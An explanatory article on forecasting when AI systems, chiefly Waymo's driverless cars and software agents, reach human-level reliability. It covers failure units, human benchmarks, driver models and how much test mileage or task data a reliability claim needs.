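# Forecasting when AI systems will reach high reliability in open-ended real-world tasks

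## What high reliability means and why driving is the usual yardstick

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask when a machine will be able to do a task. Forecasting high reliability means estimating the later date when the machine will fail at the task as rarely as a competent person does. Most of the evidence so far comes from self-driving cars, because engineers have been trying to build them for four decades. The same kind of forecast now matters for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little human direction.

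Many years can separate the two dates. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do, Patel asked Andrej Karpathy why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalled riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in an early car from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close. He now speaks of a "demo-to-product gap". About twelve years after that ride, Waymo carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. However, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several of them drove into a construction closure. This raises the question of why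 a car that could complete a perfect drive in 2014 still needed so many more years of work.

### The basic terms

Reliability is the probability that a system completes a stated unit of work (a mile, a trip, a task) without a stated kind of failure. If a delivery robot completes 990 of 1,000 trips without a collision, its reliability is about 99% per trip. Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, here 1,000 trips. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, here 10 collisions per 1,000 trips.

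Each additional nine of reliability is a tenfold fall in the failure rate. Success on 99% of trips is two nines and success on 99.9% is three, so going from two to three means cutting collisions from 10 to 1 per 1,000 trips. Karpathy calls the long process of raising reliability this way a "march of nines".

A number of nines means little without a unit, such as miles or decisions. American traffic causes about one death per 100 million miles, which is eight nines per mile. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, started from the same death rate, assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, and arrived at one fatal error in ten billion decisions, or ten nines. One reader objected that a driver can correct most wrong decisions with the next one, so few of the hundred are life-or-death decisions. Counting only those few would give fewer nines per decision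 for the same death rate.

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. In an invented example, 3 of 10 earlier machines went from first demonstration to unattended work within 15 years. A forecaster would then start with a 30% chance that a similar new machine will do the same, and adjust from there.

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. The standard definition comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that METR would expect the system to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It does not mean that the system can work unattended for two hours. METR publishes horizons at 50%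 and 80%. Even 80% is too low for driving, since a taxi that failed to complete one trip in five would be taken out of service.

### Open-ended tasks and rare events

A task is open-ended when nobody can list nearly everything that may happen during it. City driving and running a client's accounts are both open-ended. Controlling a lift is not, because it involves floors, doors and loads, and an engineer can list nearly everything that may happen. In open-ended work, each unusual situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that some unusual situation comes up often. The last remaining failures therefore come from cases that nobody listed.

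Suppose that a car handles ordinary traffic perfectly but fails at 1,000 kinds of unusual event, each of which occurs once in a million miles. An engineer might reasonably give any one of these a low priority, but together they cause a failure every 1,000 miles on average. The car would complete about 99% of ten-mile demonstrations without failing (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99), while an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year would see it fail about once a month.

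Testing helps less than one might hope, even if engineers completely and permanently fix each kind of event the first time it appears. If the events occur at random, about 370 of the 1,000 kinds (37%) will still not have appeared after a million test miles, and they will cause a failure every 2,700 miles on average. The several hundred repairs will have cut the failure rate to a little over a third of its original level, well short of the tenfold reduction needed to gain one nine.

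Real roads are harder than this in two respects. First, some kinds of event are much rarer than others, so testing reveals the common ones early and leaves those that occur once in ten million miles, or once in a hundred million. Second, repairs do not always prevent a problem from recurring. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because its software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, but the November incidents still followed. CBS News also lists incidents involving flooded streets in Georgia and Texas, school buses with their stop arms out, a power outage in San Francisco and that city's Fourth of July fireworks. These incidents have little in common, but the list cannot be used to estimate how often they happen because it does not include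 the miles driven.

This is also why a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, can mislead. *Humans are very reliable agents* gives the example of a well-known handwriting recognition test. The best models read about 99.9% of its digits correctly, and the test cannot measure much higher accuracy because it has only 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous. Such tests measure average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance.

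Some readers of *Humans are very reliable agents* reasonably objected that the comparison was unfair to machines. People can misread a scene and still avoid disaster because they slow down when something looks odd, and because engineers have spent a century making roads more forgiving. A machine could gain several nines of reliability through the same caution. But caution can also make a machine useless, as it did for passengers in the robotaxis that shut down during the San Francisco power outage.

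### Reached, demonstrated and deployed

Forecasts of reliability often conflate three dates that can be years apart. A system *reaches* a failure rate when its true rate falls to that level. The rate is *demonstrated* when there are enough data to show it. The system is *deployed* when it comes into wide use.

Nobody can directly observe when an AI system becomes highly reliable. A car might become as safe as a human driver without any visible change. Proof comes later, and much later when failures are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles through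 June 2026, but even over that distance ordinary American traffic would produce only about three deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence before release. Some use on public roads therefore has to come before the proof, and Waymo works in that order. It decides whether a software version is ready using a safety case, a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Waymo describes its published crash record as a check on that judgement after release. A forecaster who waits for statistical proof will therefore date the achievement later than the company deploying the cars, even if both judge the cars correctly.

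Proof of reliability also rests on past performance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the technology today may differ from the technology that drove many of the recorded miles. An update can raise or lower the failure rate, and either way the new version starts with few recorded miles of its own.

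Deployment depends on more than the failure rate. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo was running in 15 American cities and giving more than half a million rides a week. By the company's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. In the same month, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every market. The two judgements are compatible because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, and the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as injury crashes on any road. The regulator was worried about what the cars might do around construction workers. Reliability always belongs to an operating domain, meaning the places,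 conditions and task types in which a system is allowed to work, and a good record in one domain does not carry over to another.

Cost also matters, and Karpathy told Patel that driverless taxis were still uneconomical. He also said that remote staff help the cars more than passengers might expect, though he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system. Reimer likewise says that people behind the scenes step in when vehicles get into difficulty, and to that extent the cars' record reflects human help. Karpathy will count self-driving as finished when people no longer need a driving licence. Someone else might count it as finished when people can pay for a ride with nobody in the front seat, which anyone in central Phoenix can already do. Because their definitions differ, the two could give dates many years apart even if they agreed on every fact about the cars.

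### Why forecasters use driving

Driving is the usual yardstick largely because it is well documented. American officials estimate the total miles driven nationally each year, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses that exposure to calculate a death rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, in a record that goes back to 1975. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. These figures provide a human benchmark, the failure rate of a specified group of people doing the same work under the same conditions. Few other occupations have one; for example, there is no comparable public count of the contracts that lawyers draft, or of the share that contain a costly mistake.

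Operators of driverless cars must also report their crashes to NHTSA, including minor contact that damages property, so reporters and academics can count the crashes themselves. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before. The fleet had also grown, so the increase alone is weak evidence about safety. Calculating a failure rate requires dividing crashes by miles driven. Of the 186 crashes so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stationary. Crash data for human drivers are less complete, since NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

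Driving is also a useful yardstick because people have been trying to automate it for forty years. Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s and mentions a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. No other open-ended task has both such a long history of attempts and a public record of how the latest ones are going.

Driving may still be a poor guide to other work. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the time spent developing self-driving cars went on perception, which meant getting a machine to recognise what was in front of it and respond sensibly to something slightly unfamiliar. Today's language and vision models already have much of that ability, so putting them into a new job might resemble moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Another copy of a model is also far cheaper than another taxi. Karpathy agreed that software spreads much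 more easily than anything physical, but he was less sure how much of the needed ability the models already have, since they still make mistakes. He added that software engineering involves a much wider range of problems than driving, and that one mistake in production code can leak the personal data of millions of people.

The disagreement is about why self-driving cars took so long to develop. If the main reason was perception and hardware, the history of driving overstates how long other kinds of work will take. If it was rare events, that history applies wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Waymo's problems in 2026 give some support to the second explanation, because its cars drove into construction zones even though they could already see well enough to provide half a million rides a week. This evidence isn't conclusive, since failing to recognise a closure is partly a failure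 of perception.

### The evidence for a forecast

A forecast of high reliability can draw on four kinds of evidence. Operating data record how much systems have been used outside the laboratory and how often they failed, which gives the current failure rate. Failure-rate trends show how fast that rate has been falling, and so how long it might take to reach the required reliability at the same pace. Base rates from past automation show how long earlier machines took to go from a working demonstration to unattended use. Benchmark trends, including the growth of METR's time horizons, cover many tasks that have no operating data, though usually at success rates far below what unattended work requires.

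## Choosing the failure, the unit and the human benchmark

A forecaster has to decide exactly what the machine must achieve before turning any of this evidence into a date. The forecast "AI will drive as safely as people by 2030" is ambiguous because it could refer to deaths on all American roads or to minor collisions in central Phoenix. Six choices remove most of this ambiguity.

| Choice | Too vague to check | Possible to check |
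|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving cars | One company's driverless taxis, including any software updates during the year |
| Operating domain | On the road | Surface streets in Phoenix, whenever the service runs |
| Failure | An accident | A crash with any reported injury, whoever caused it |
| Unit of exposure | None given | A million miles with nobody at the wheel |
| Human comparison group | A person | All car drivers on the same streets in the same year |
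| Permitted human help | Drives itself | Remote staff may answer the car's questions but may not steer or brake |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a team at Waymo, made most of these choices explicit in a study of the company's crashes. They included only ride-hailing trips in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with no human driver in the car or at a remote desk. One of their measures was how many vehicles per million miles were in crashes with any reported injury.

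A crash rate for human drivers can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive a million miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in two million vehicle miles, or 0.5 per million, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per million. A company that runs driverless taxis counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so it needs to compare that count with the rate of crashed vehicles for human drivers. If it used the rate of crashes instead, its cars could look twice as dangerous as human drivers when they were equally safe.

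The definition of failure also has to account for who caused the crash. Many of the Waymo crashes in the Los Angeles Times' count happened while the car was stationary. A forecaster can reasonably exclude crashes that somebody else caused, but only if the human figure excludes them too. People also treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a human driver, as Schneier points out in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, though he expects this to change. A forecast of when the public will accept driverless cars may therefore need a stricter target than a forecast of when the cars will be as safe as human drivers.

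Human help can hide failures. If a safety driver takes over or the system hands control back, this disengagement may prevent a crash that would otherwise have counted. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo's researchers simulated what would have happened without the disengagement. If the car's simulated path overlapped with another road user's, they used a model of human reactions to work out whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. This recovers some of the hidden failures, but the result depends on how well the model predicts the other person's reaction.

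### How the unit changes the number of nines

If *f* is the failure rate per unit, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *f*. The table applies this formula to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock used as their benchmark. The driving lifetime is an assumed 780,000 miles, or 13,000 miles a year for 60 years.

| Unit | Deaths per unit | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, at 100 a mile | 1 in 9.2 billion | 10.0 |
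| Mile | 1 in 92 million | 8.0 |
| Ten-mile trip | 1 in 9.2 million | 7.0 |
| Year of driving | 1 in 7,100 | 3.8 |
| Driving lifetime | 1 in 118 | 2.1 |

Every row describes the same driving. The chance of at least one failure in *n* units is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is close to *nf* when *nf* is small. Making the unit *n* times longer therefore removes about log₁₀ *n* nines, and going from a mile to a lifetime removes 5.9. A car advertised as having "seven nines" of reliability might be as safe as the average driver if the unit is a ten-mile trip, but it would be about ten times as deadly if the unit is a mile.

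The human benchmark also depends on which failure is counted. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 6.1 and 5.7 nines per mile. Counting reported crashes instead of deaths lowers the benchmark by more than two nines. Over a driving lifetime, the same figures imply about 1.5 reported crashes per person, and nines are no longer very useful because most people would have at least one crash.

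It helps to choose a unit that somebody other than the operator can count. Odometers record miles, but nobody records decisions.

### Vance's estimates of human reliability

The figure of 100 decisions a mile comes from Alyssa Vance, who wrote *Humans are very reliable agents* to explain why self-driving had fallen behind other uses of AI. She attributed the lag to the gap between the average performance that benchmarks measure and the human-level worst-case performance that driving and many other jobs require.

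The best machine figure she cited was about 99.997%, or one failure in about 33,000, from text-generation models at Redwood Research, a laboratory that was studying worst-case performance. Her figure for human drivers, one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, is roughly 300,000 times better. Her percentages for drivers and pilots each have one nine too many (1 in 10 billion is 99.99999999%), a mistake that is easier to avoid with fractions.

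Her other estimates use the same method. Before the pandemic, airlines flew around 40 million commercial flights a year with a handful of fatal crashes. If a pilot has 100 chances per flight to crash the plane, pilots make about one fatal mistake per billion chances. Cosmetic surgery on healthy patients kills about 1 in 300,000. If an operation includes 200 chances to kill the patient, a machine would need to fail no more than once in 60 million chances to match that record.

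Each estimate combines an observed rate with a guess about how many chances there were to fail. Each guess adds about two nines. Without the guess, cosmetic surgery has about five and a half nines per operation, which is still far above the text models' 99.997%. But these figures also use different units, since the models' rate is per piece of text and the human rates are per operation or per mile. The comparison is good evidence that human standards are high, but much weaker evidence for any particular size of gap.

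Several readers thought that Vance had credited people with the wrong kind of reliability. One recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it. If that is right, pilots make about 20 errors on a two-hour flight and still almost never crash, so they are far more reliable per flight than per action. A machine could match their safety by making fewer errors or by recovering from more of them, so a target that counted every error would measure the wrong thing.

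Readers credited tools and procedures, as well as safer roads, for people's reliability. Generations of better instruments and training made surgery far less deadly. People have also had a long time to redesign or abandon jobs they often failed at, so the remaining jobs tend to suit them. Someone replied that this makes no practical difference, because people are still the more reliable choice if they can use the procedures and machines cannot. That seems correct for deciding whom to employ today, but for a forecast it matters whether a machine can use the same safeguards. A wide road shoulder helps any car, but a checklist written to catch a tired surgeon's mistakes may not catch a machine's.

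Vance also estimated how rarely gun owners kill someone by accident, and a reader asked why suicides and homicides did not count as failures. One answer was that deliberate killing resembles an AI system pursuing the wrong goals rather than making mistakes. A forecaster can include or exclude deliberate harm, but has to do the same for humans and AI systems.

### Which humans to compare with

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to calculate. Kalra and Paddock included all motor vehicles in theirs, even motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall rate, because they thought all travel might eventually take place in autonomous vehicles. One of Vance's readers objected that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, and that a self-driving car should have to match a rested, attentive driver. Another replied that if robots replaced every driver,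 the change in deaths would depend on the average across all drivers, including drunk ones.

Both readers have a point because they are answering different questions. Replacing all human drivers would stop adding deaths roughly when the cars became as safe as the average driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes work by Kalra and David Groves on this policy question, and quotes a former chief regulator who asked how many people would die while the country waited for perfect cars. A passenger deciding whether to get in would reasonably want the car to drive better than she does, and she may be safer than the average driver because she never drives drunk.

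The average also varies by place. FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a federal estimate of 0.62 deaths per 100 million miles for Minnesota, against the national 1.02. A fleet that matched the national rate but operated only in Minnesota would kill about 65% more people per mile than the state's traffic does. Local rates can also change quickly. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the Illinois rate fell from 1.11 to 0.88 in a year. The national rate is steadier. NHTSA put it at 1.08 in 2014, close to the 2025 figure. A target should therefore specify the place and whether the benchmark is a fixed number or the human rate in the year the forecast comes due.

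Nobody publishes a death rate for sober drivers, but it can be roughly estimated. Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026) reports a National Safety Council figure that 30% of traffic deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. Removing that share from the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles leaves about 0.77. The true rate for sober drivers would be slightly higher, because the calculation should also exclude the miles driven by drunk drivers, which nobody counts. Kalra and Paddock cite older federal figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. They warn against adding these up, because one crash can involve several factors, and those factors may not have caused it.

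These differences are small on the scale of nines. Removing 30% of deaths raises the benchmark by about 0.15 of a nine, and halving the death rate would raise it by 0.3. Counting deaths instead of crashes has a much larger effect. Even so, these small differences can move a forecast by years, because halving the benchmark failure rate delays the date by however long the system takes to halve its own failure rate.

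Professional drivers are the natural comparison for a robotaxi service because, as one of Vance's readers observed, a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober. The reader added that cheaper taxis might also replace trips that drunk or tired people would otherwise drive themselves. The right comparison group therefore depends partly on what the service costs and who switches to it.

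In many jobs, people also work with colleagues. The record for commercial flying includes the work of co-pilots, air-traffic controllers and mechanics, so it shows how reliable the whole system is. An unsupervised machine would have to match a team to equal that record. One pilot working alone would be an easier benchmark, but there is little data on this because airlines avoid having pilots fly alone.

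### Models of an attentive driver

Crash statistics do not isolate sober, attentive drivers well, so researchers have tried to simulate one. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. It gives a response time and an evasive manoeuvre for a driver who is about to crash. According to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), NIEON's simulated braking is much like that of an earlier Japanese model, with the force building steadily to a maximum, but its response is timed from when events become surprising. Waymo fitted the response times to data on people who had their eyes on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company compares its cars with NIEON to test their readiness, and can make the test stricter by speeding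 up the model's response. This is similar to choosing a higher percentile of human drivers as the benchmark.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver responding to somebody else's dangerous move first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON, a model of a driver who is always attentive. Waymo's software prevented 12 of 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The risk of serious injury was also lower with the software than with NIEON in every case. A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence, and it comes from Waymo's own researchers. However, NIEON is a demanding benchmark, since Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real person is always attentive.

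The comparison also doesn't measure how well a driver stays out of conflicts. Waymo notes that NIEON starts from the situation the automated car was in when the conflict began, so the test covers only what happens after that. A car that drives into construction zones could therefore still do well. Suppose that a car gets into two conflicts per million miles and avoids a crash in 75% of them, while an attentive person gets into one and avoids a crash in 62.5%. The car does better on the test but crashes 0.5 times per million miles, compared with 0.375 for the person.

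Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since built a fuller model. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) present it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published in *Nature Communications* in June. Waymo (2026) calls it ReD, for Reference Driver, and describes it as a benchmark for a careful and competent human driver. The model draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprise.

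The simulated driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast the image is growing, and cannot detect growth below a threshold. It then generates many possible paths for the vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic rules. At each moment it scores how badly its current plan seems likely to turn out, and adds up the scores. It searches for a new plan only when the total passes a set level. It tries a limited number of plans and weighs the risk of collision against hard braking, lost speed and leaving the lane. Moving its foot from one pedal to the other takes a further 0.2 seconds.

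Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car crossing into the lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third, a car turning right into the driver's path at an intersection. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a Canadian driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model does more than fit the data used to tune it, though each test involved only one other vehicle, which never reacted to the driver.

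The model also tends to crash in the situations where people do. Most people in a British simulator study hit the oncoming car when it headed straight for them at a medium angle, and the model hit it in 82.3% of runs. With ten times as many candidate plans, it still crashed in 51.6%. An automated car could therefore match this benchmark in that situation while crashing four times out of five. The benchmark seems a fair description of people, but a regulator might reasonably expect more of a computer, which can consider far more plans.

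Waymo says that ReD can also represent how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict at all. That would fill NIEON's largest gap, but the comparisons with human data in the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) all begin with another driver doing something dangerous. The model also does not account for fog, rain or darkness. Four of the preprint's seven authors worked for Waymo, and it discloses that the company paid for part of the Delft research. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test the model on situations its authors did not choose.

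### The same choices for paying invoices

Office work needs the same six choices, usually with much less data. For an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers, a checkable target might specify a named product, invoices under $10,000 from approved suppliers, and a year of use at one company. A failure could be any payment that goes to the wrong account, is for the wrong amount or repeats an earlier one. Late payments would need a separate limit, because otherwise the agent could avoid failure by paying nobody. The figures that follow are invented.

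Suppose that the company pays 2,000 invoices a month and the agent gets 99.9% of them right (three nines). It would make two wrong payments in an average month, and only about 14% of months would pass without a mistake (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). If each invoice has ten details that must all be correct, the agent has to get about 99.99% of details right (four nines) to reach 99.9% per invoice. A salesperson could truthfully quote the four nines to a finance director who cares about how many months are free of mistakes.

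Referrals to staff can account for much of the reliability. One of Vance's readers suggested that a digit-reading program could gain several nines by declining to answer on the most confusing 0.2% of images, although another doubted that programs could yet tell which those were. Suppose the agent working alone would get 20 of its 2,000 invoices wrong, and 18 of those 20 are among 40 odd-looking invoices that it passes to a clerk. If the clerk pays all 40 correctly, two mistakes remain, and the failure rate drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The office has gained a nine, but the agent is no better at paying invoices. A target should therefore limit the share of invoices the agent may refer.

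The human benchmark could be one clerk or the whole department. If a clerk makes a mistake on 1 invoice in 200, and a manager who checks the payments catches 90% of the mistakes, the department's failure rate is 1 in 2,000. An agent that fails once in 1,000 is five times as reliable as the clerk and half as reliable as the department. If the same manager checked the agent's work and still caught 90% of the mistakes, the failure rate would fall to 1 in 10,000. But she has learned to look for the mistakes that clerks make. If she caught only 40% of the agent's, about 1 payment in 1,700 would still be wrong, which is worse than the 1 in 2,000 she and the clerk achieve together.

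## Calculating how much operating data a reliability claim needs

Once a forecaster has fixed the target, they can calculate how much operation is needed to show that a system meets it. This amount affects the forecast date because operating data takes time to collect, as when a fleet of cars accumulates miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, to measure their failure rate precisely, and to show that they are safer by a given margin.

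### A test with no failures

If a car has reliability *R* per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is *R*ⁿ. Suppose a car is as deadly as the average human driver was in 2013, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It has a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence of safety. Its chance falls to 34% over 100 million miles. An assessor who requires 275 million miles without a death would pass this car only 5% of the time, and a deadlier car even less often.

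Kalra and Paddock write the confidence as *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, where *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and *n* is the number of failure-free miles driven. Solving for *n* gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), which is 275 million miles when *C* is 0.95 and *R* is 0.9999999891. When failures are rare, ln(*R*) is almost exactly minus the failure rate, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the distance needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the 3 becomes 0.7 and the distance is 64 million miles. At 99%, it becomes 4.6 and the distance is about 420 million miles.

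Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets have since grown. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and it added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

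A real fleet will have some failures. To allow for *k* of them, Kalra and Paddock replace *R*ⁿ with the chance that a car failing at exactly the target rate would have *k* failures or fewer. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The table applies the same calculation to the human rates for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190), and to a software agent that should succeed on 99.9% of tasks. The last column gives the chance that a system with a failure rate 80% below the target would pass.

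| Failures during the test | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes | Tasks for 99.9% success | Chance of passing if 80% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 or fewer | 435 million | 6.2 million | 2.5 million | about 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 or fewer | 578 million | 8.2 million | 3.3 million | about 6,290 | 87% |

The assessor has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose a company starts with the row for no deaths, extends the test to 435 million miles after one death, and extends it again to 578 million after a second. A car that is only as safe as the average human driver then has three opportunities to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 9%.

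### Measuring the rate and proving an improvement

Passing the test shows that the failure rate is below a limit, but not how far below. To measure the rate, an assessor has to observe failures. At 95% confidence, the margin of error on a count of *x* failures is about 1.96/√*x* of the count. Reducing it to 20% takes about 96 failures, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the 100-car fleet. Safer cars have to drive further to produce the same number of failures, so cars that were ten times as safe would need about 88 billion miles.

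Proving an improvement is harder still when the improvement is small. Suppose that driverless cars really do kill 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed to show this is

*n* = λ × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂)/(*H* − λ)]²

where *H* is the human death rate and λ is the cars' true rate. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645, which limits to 5% the chance of declaring cars safer when they are only as safe as people. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power of the test, meaning the chance that cars which really are 20% safer will pass. With *z*₂ at zero the power is 50% and the answer is about 5 billion miles. For 80% power *z*₂ is 0.842 and the answer is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100-car fleet. Anyone who quotes the 5 billion figure is describing a test that the safer cars would fail half the time. For an improvement of 5%, the requirement at 80% power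 is 215 billion miles.

Large safety improvements take far fewer miles to prove. But the formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. For cars that are 80% safer, it gives about 177 million miles, which is too low because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. The exact calculation in the table gives such cars an 87% chance of passing within 578 million miles. A forecaster should therefore estimate how much safer the cars are likely to be before concluding that proof will take billions of miles.

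Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would increase the number of miles required. Kalra and Paddock point out that a different policy question could require fewer miles. For example, a regulator who expects the cars to be better than human drivers might ask only whether they are no more than slightly worse.

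### The same calculation for a software agent

A software agent needs 2,995 consecutive successes to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that it succeeds on 99.9% of tasks. The company in the earlier example, which pays 2,000 invoices a month, would process that many in about six weeks. Checking the results is harder. If an expert needs an hour per task, checking all 2,995 takes about a year and a half of full-time work. Each additional nine of reliability requires about ten times as many successes, so a claim of 99.99% takes about 30,000. A perfect score on a 500-task benchmark supports a claim of only 99.4%.

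An agent that succeeds on exactly 99.9% of tasks will probably not pass, because it has only a 5% chance of 2,995 successes in a row. An agent that succeeds on 99.99% has a 74% chance. A developer who wants a good chance of passing at the first attempt therefore needs an agent that fails about a tenth as often as the claim allows.

### What the calculation assumes

These figures all assume a constant failure rate, which in practice means that the software and its surroundings do not change. Reimer points out that Waymo's software changes constantly, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, suggests that updates may come weekly. If Waymo replaced its software every week and kept driving at its 2026 pace, each version would cover about 4 million miles. That is just enough for a claim about injuries, if nobody is hurt, and about a seventieth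 of the mileage required for a claim about deaths.

Discarding all earlier miles after each update would be too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) partly defend assuming a constant failure rate. They argue that if a simple backup system prevents most accidents, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the main driving software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software also changes which mistakes the backup has to catch.

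The test also has to resemble the work the system will do. Suppose an agent passes its 2,995-task test on domestic invoices, and the company then uses it on a mix that includes 10% foreign invoices. If it gets 2% of the foreign ones wrong, those mistakes alone put its overall failure rate at 0.2%, twice the limit. Similarly, cars accumulate miles fastest on freeways, where deaths per mile are lower than on most other roads. A fleet tested mostly on freeways could pass a test based on the national average and still be less safe than human drivers in cities.

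Independence is the easiest assumption to overlook. Suppose a developer gets 3,000 successes by running 300 different tasks ten times each, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. The repeats add no evidence, so the record supports a claim of 99% reliability rather than 99.9%.

Long runs of easy conditions cause a similar problem for self-driving cars. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled an assessor who has some doubt about whether successive outcomes are independent. As failure-free results accumulated, the confidence the assessor could justify first rose, then eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean run can mean that the system is reliable or that it has spent a long time in conditions where it rarely fails, and the assessor cannot tell which from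 more of the same data. The model is deliberately pessimistic, and the decline comes later when the assessor has less doubt, but the result is still a reason to vary test conditions as well as run longer tests.

### Adding evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only what happens on the road. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that also counts what an assessor already has reason to believe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which extends the method, suggests that this prior evidence could include simulated driving and how similar systems performed after passing the same checks. The paper puts particular weight on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods, which do not work well for machine learning.

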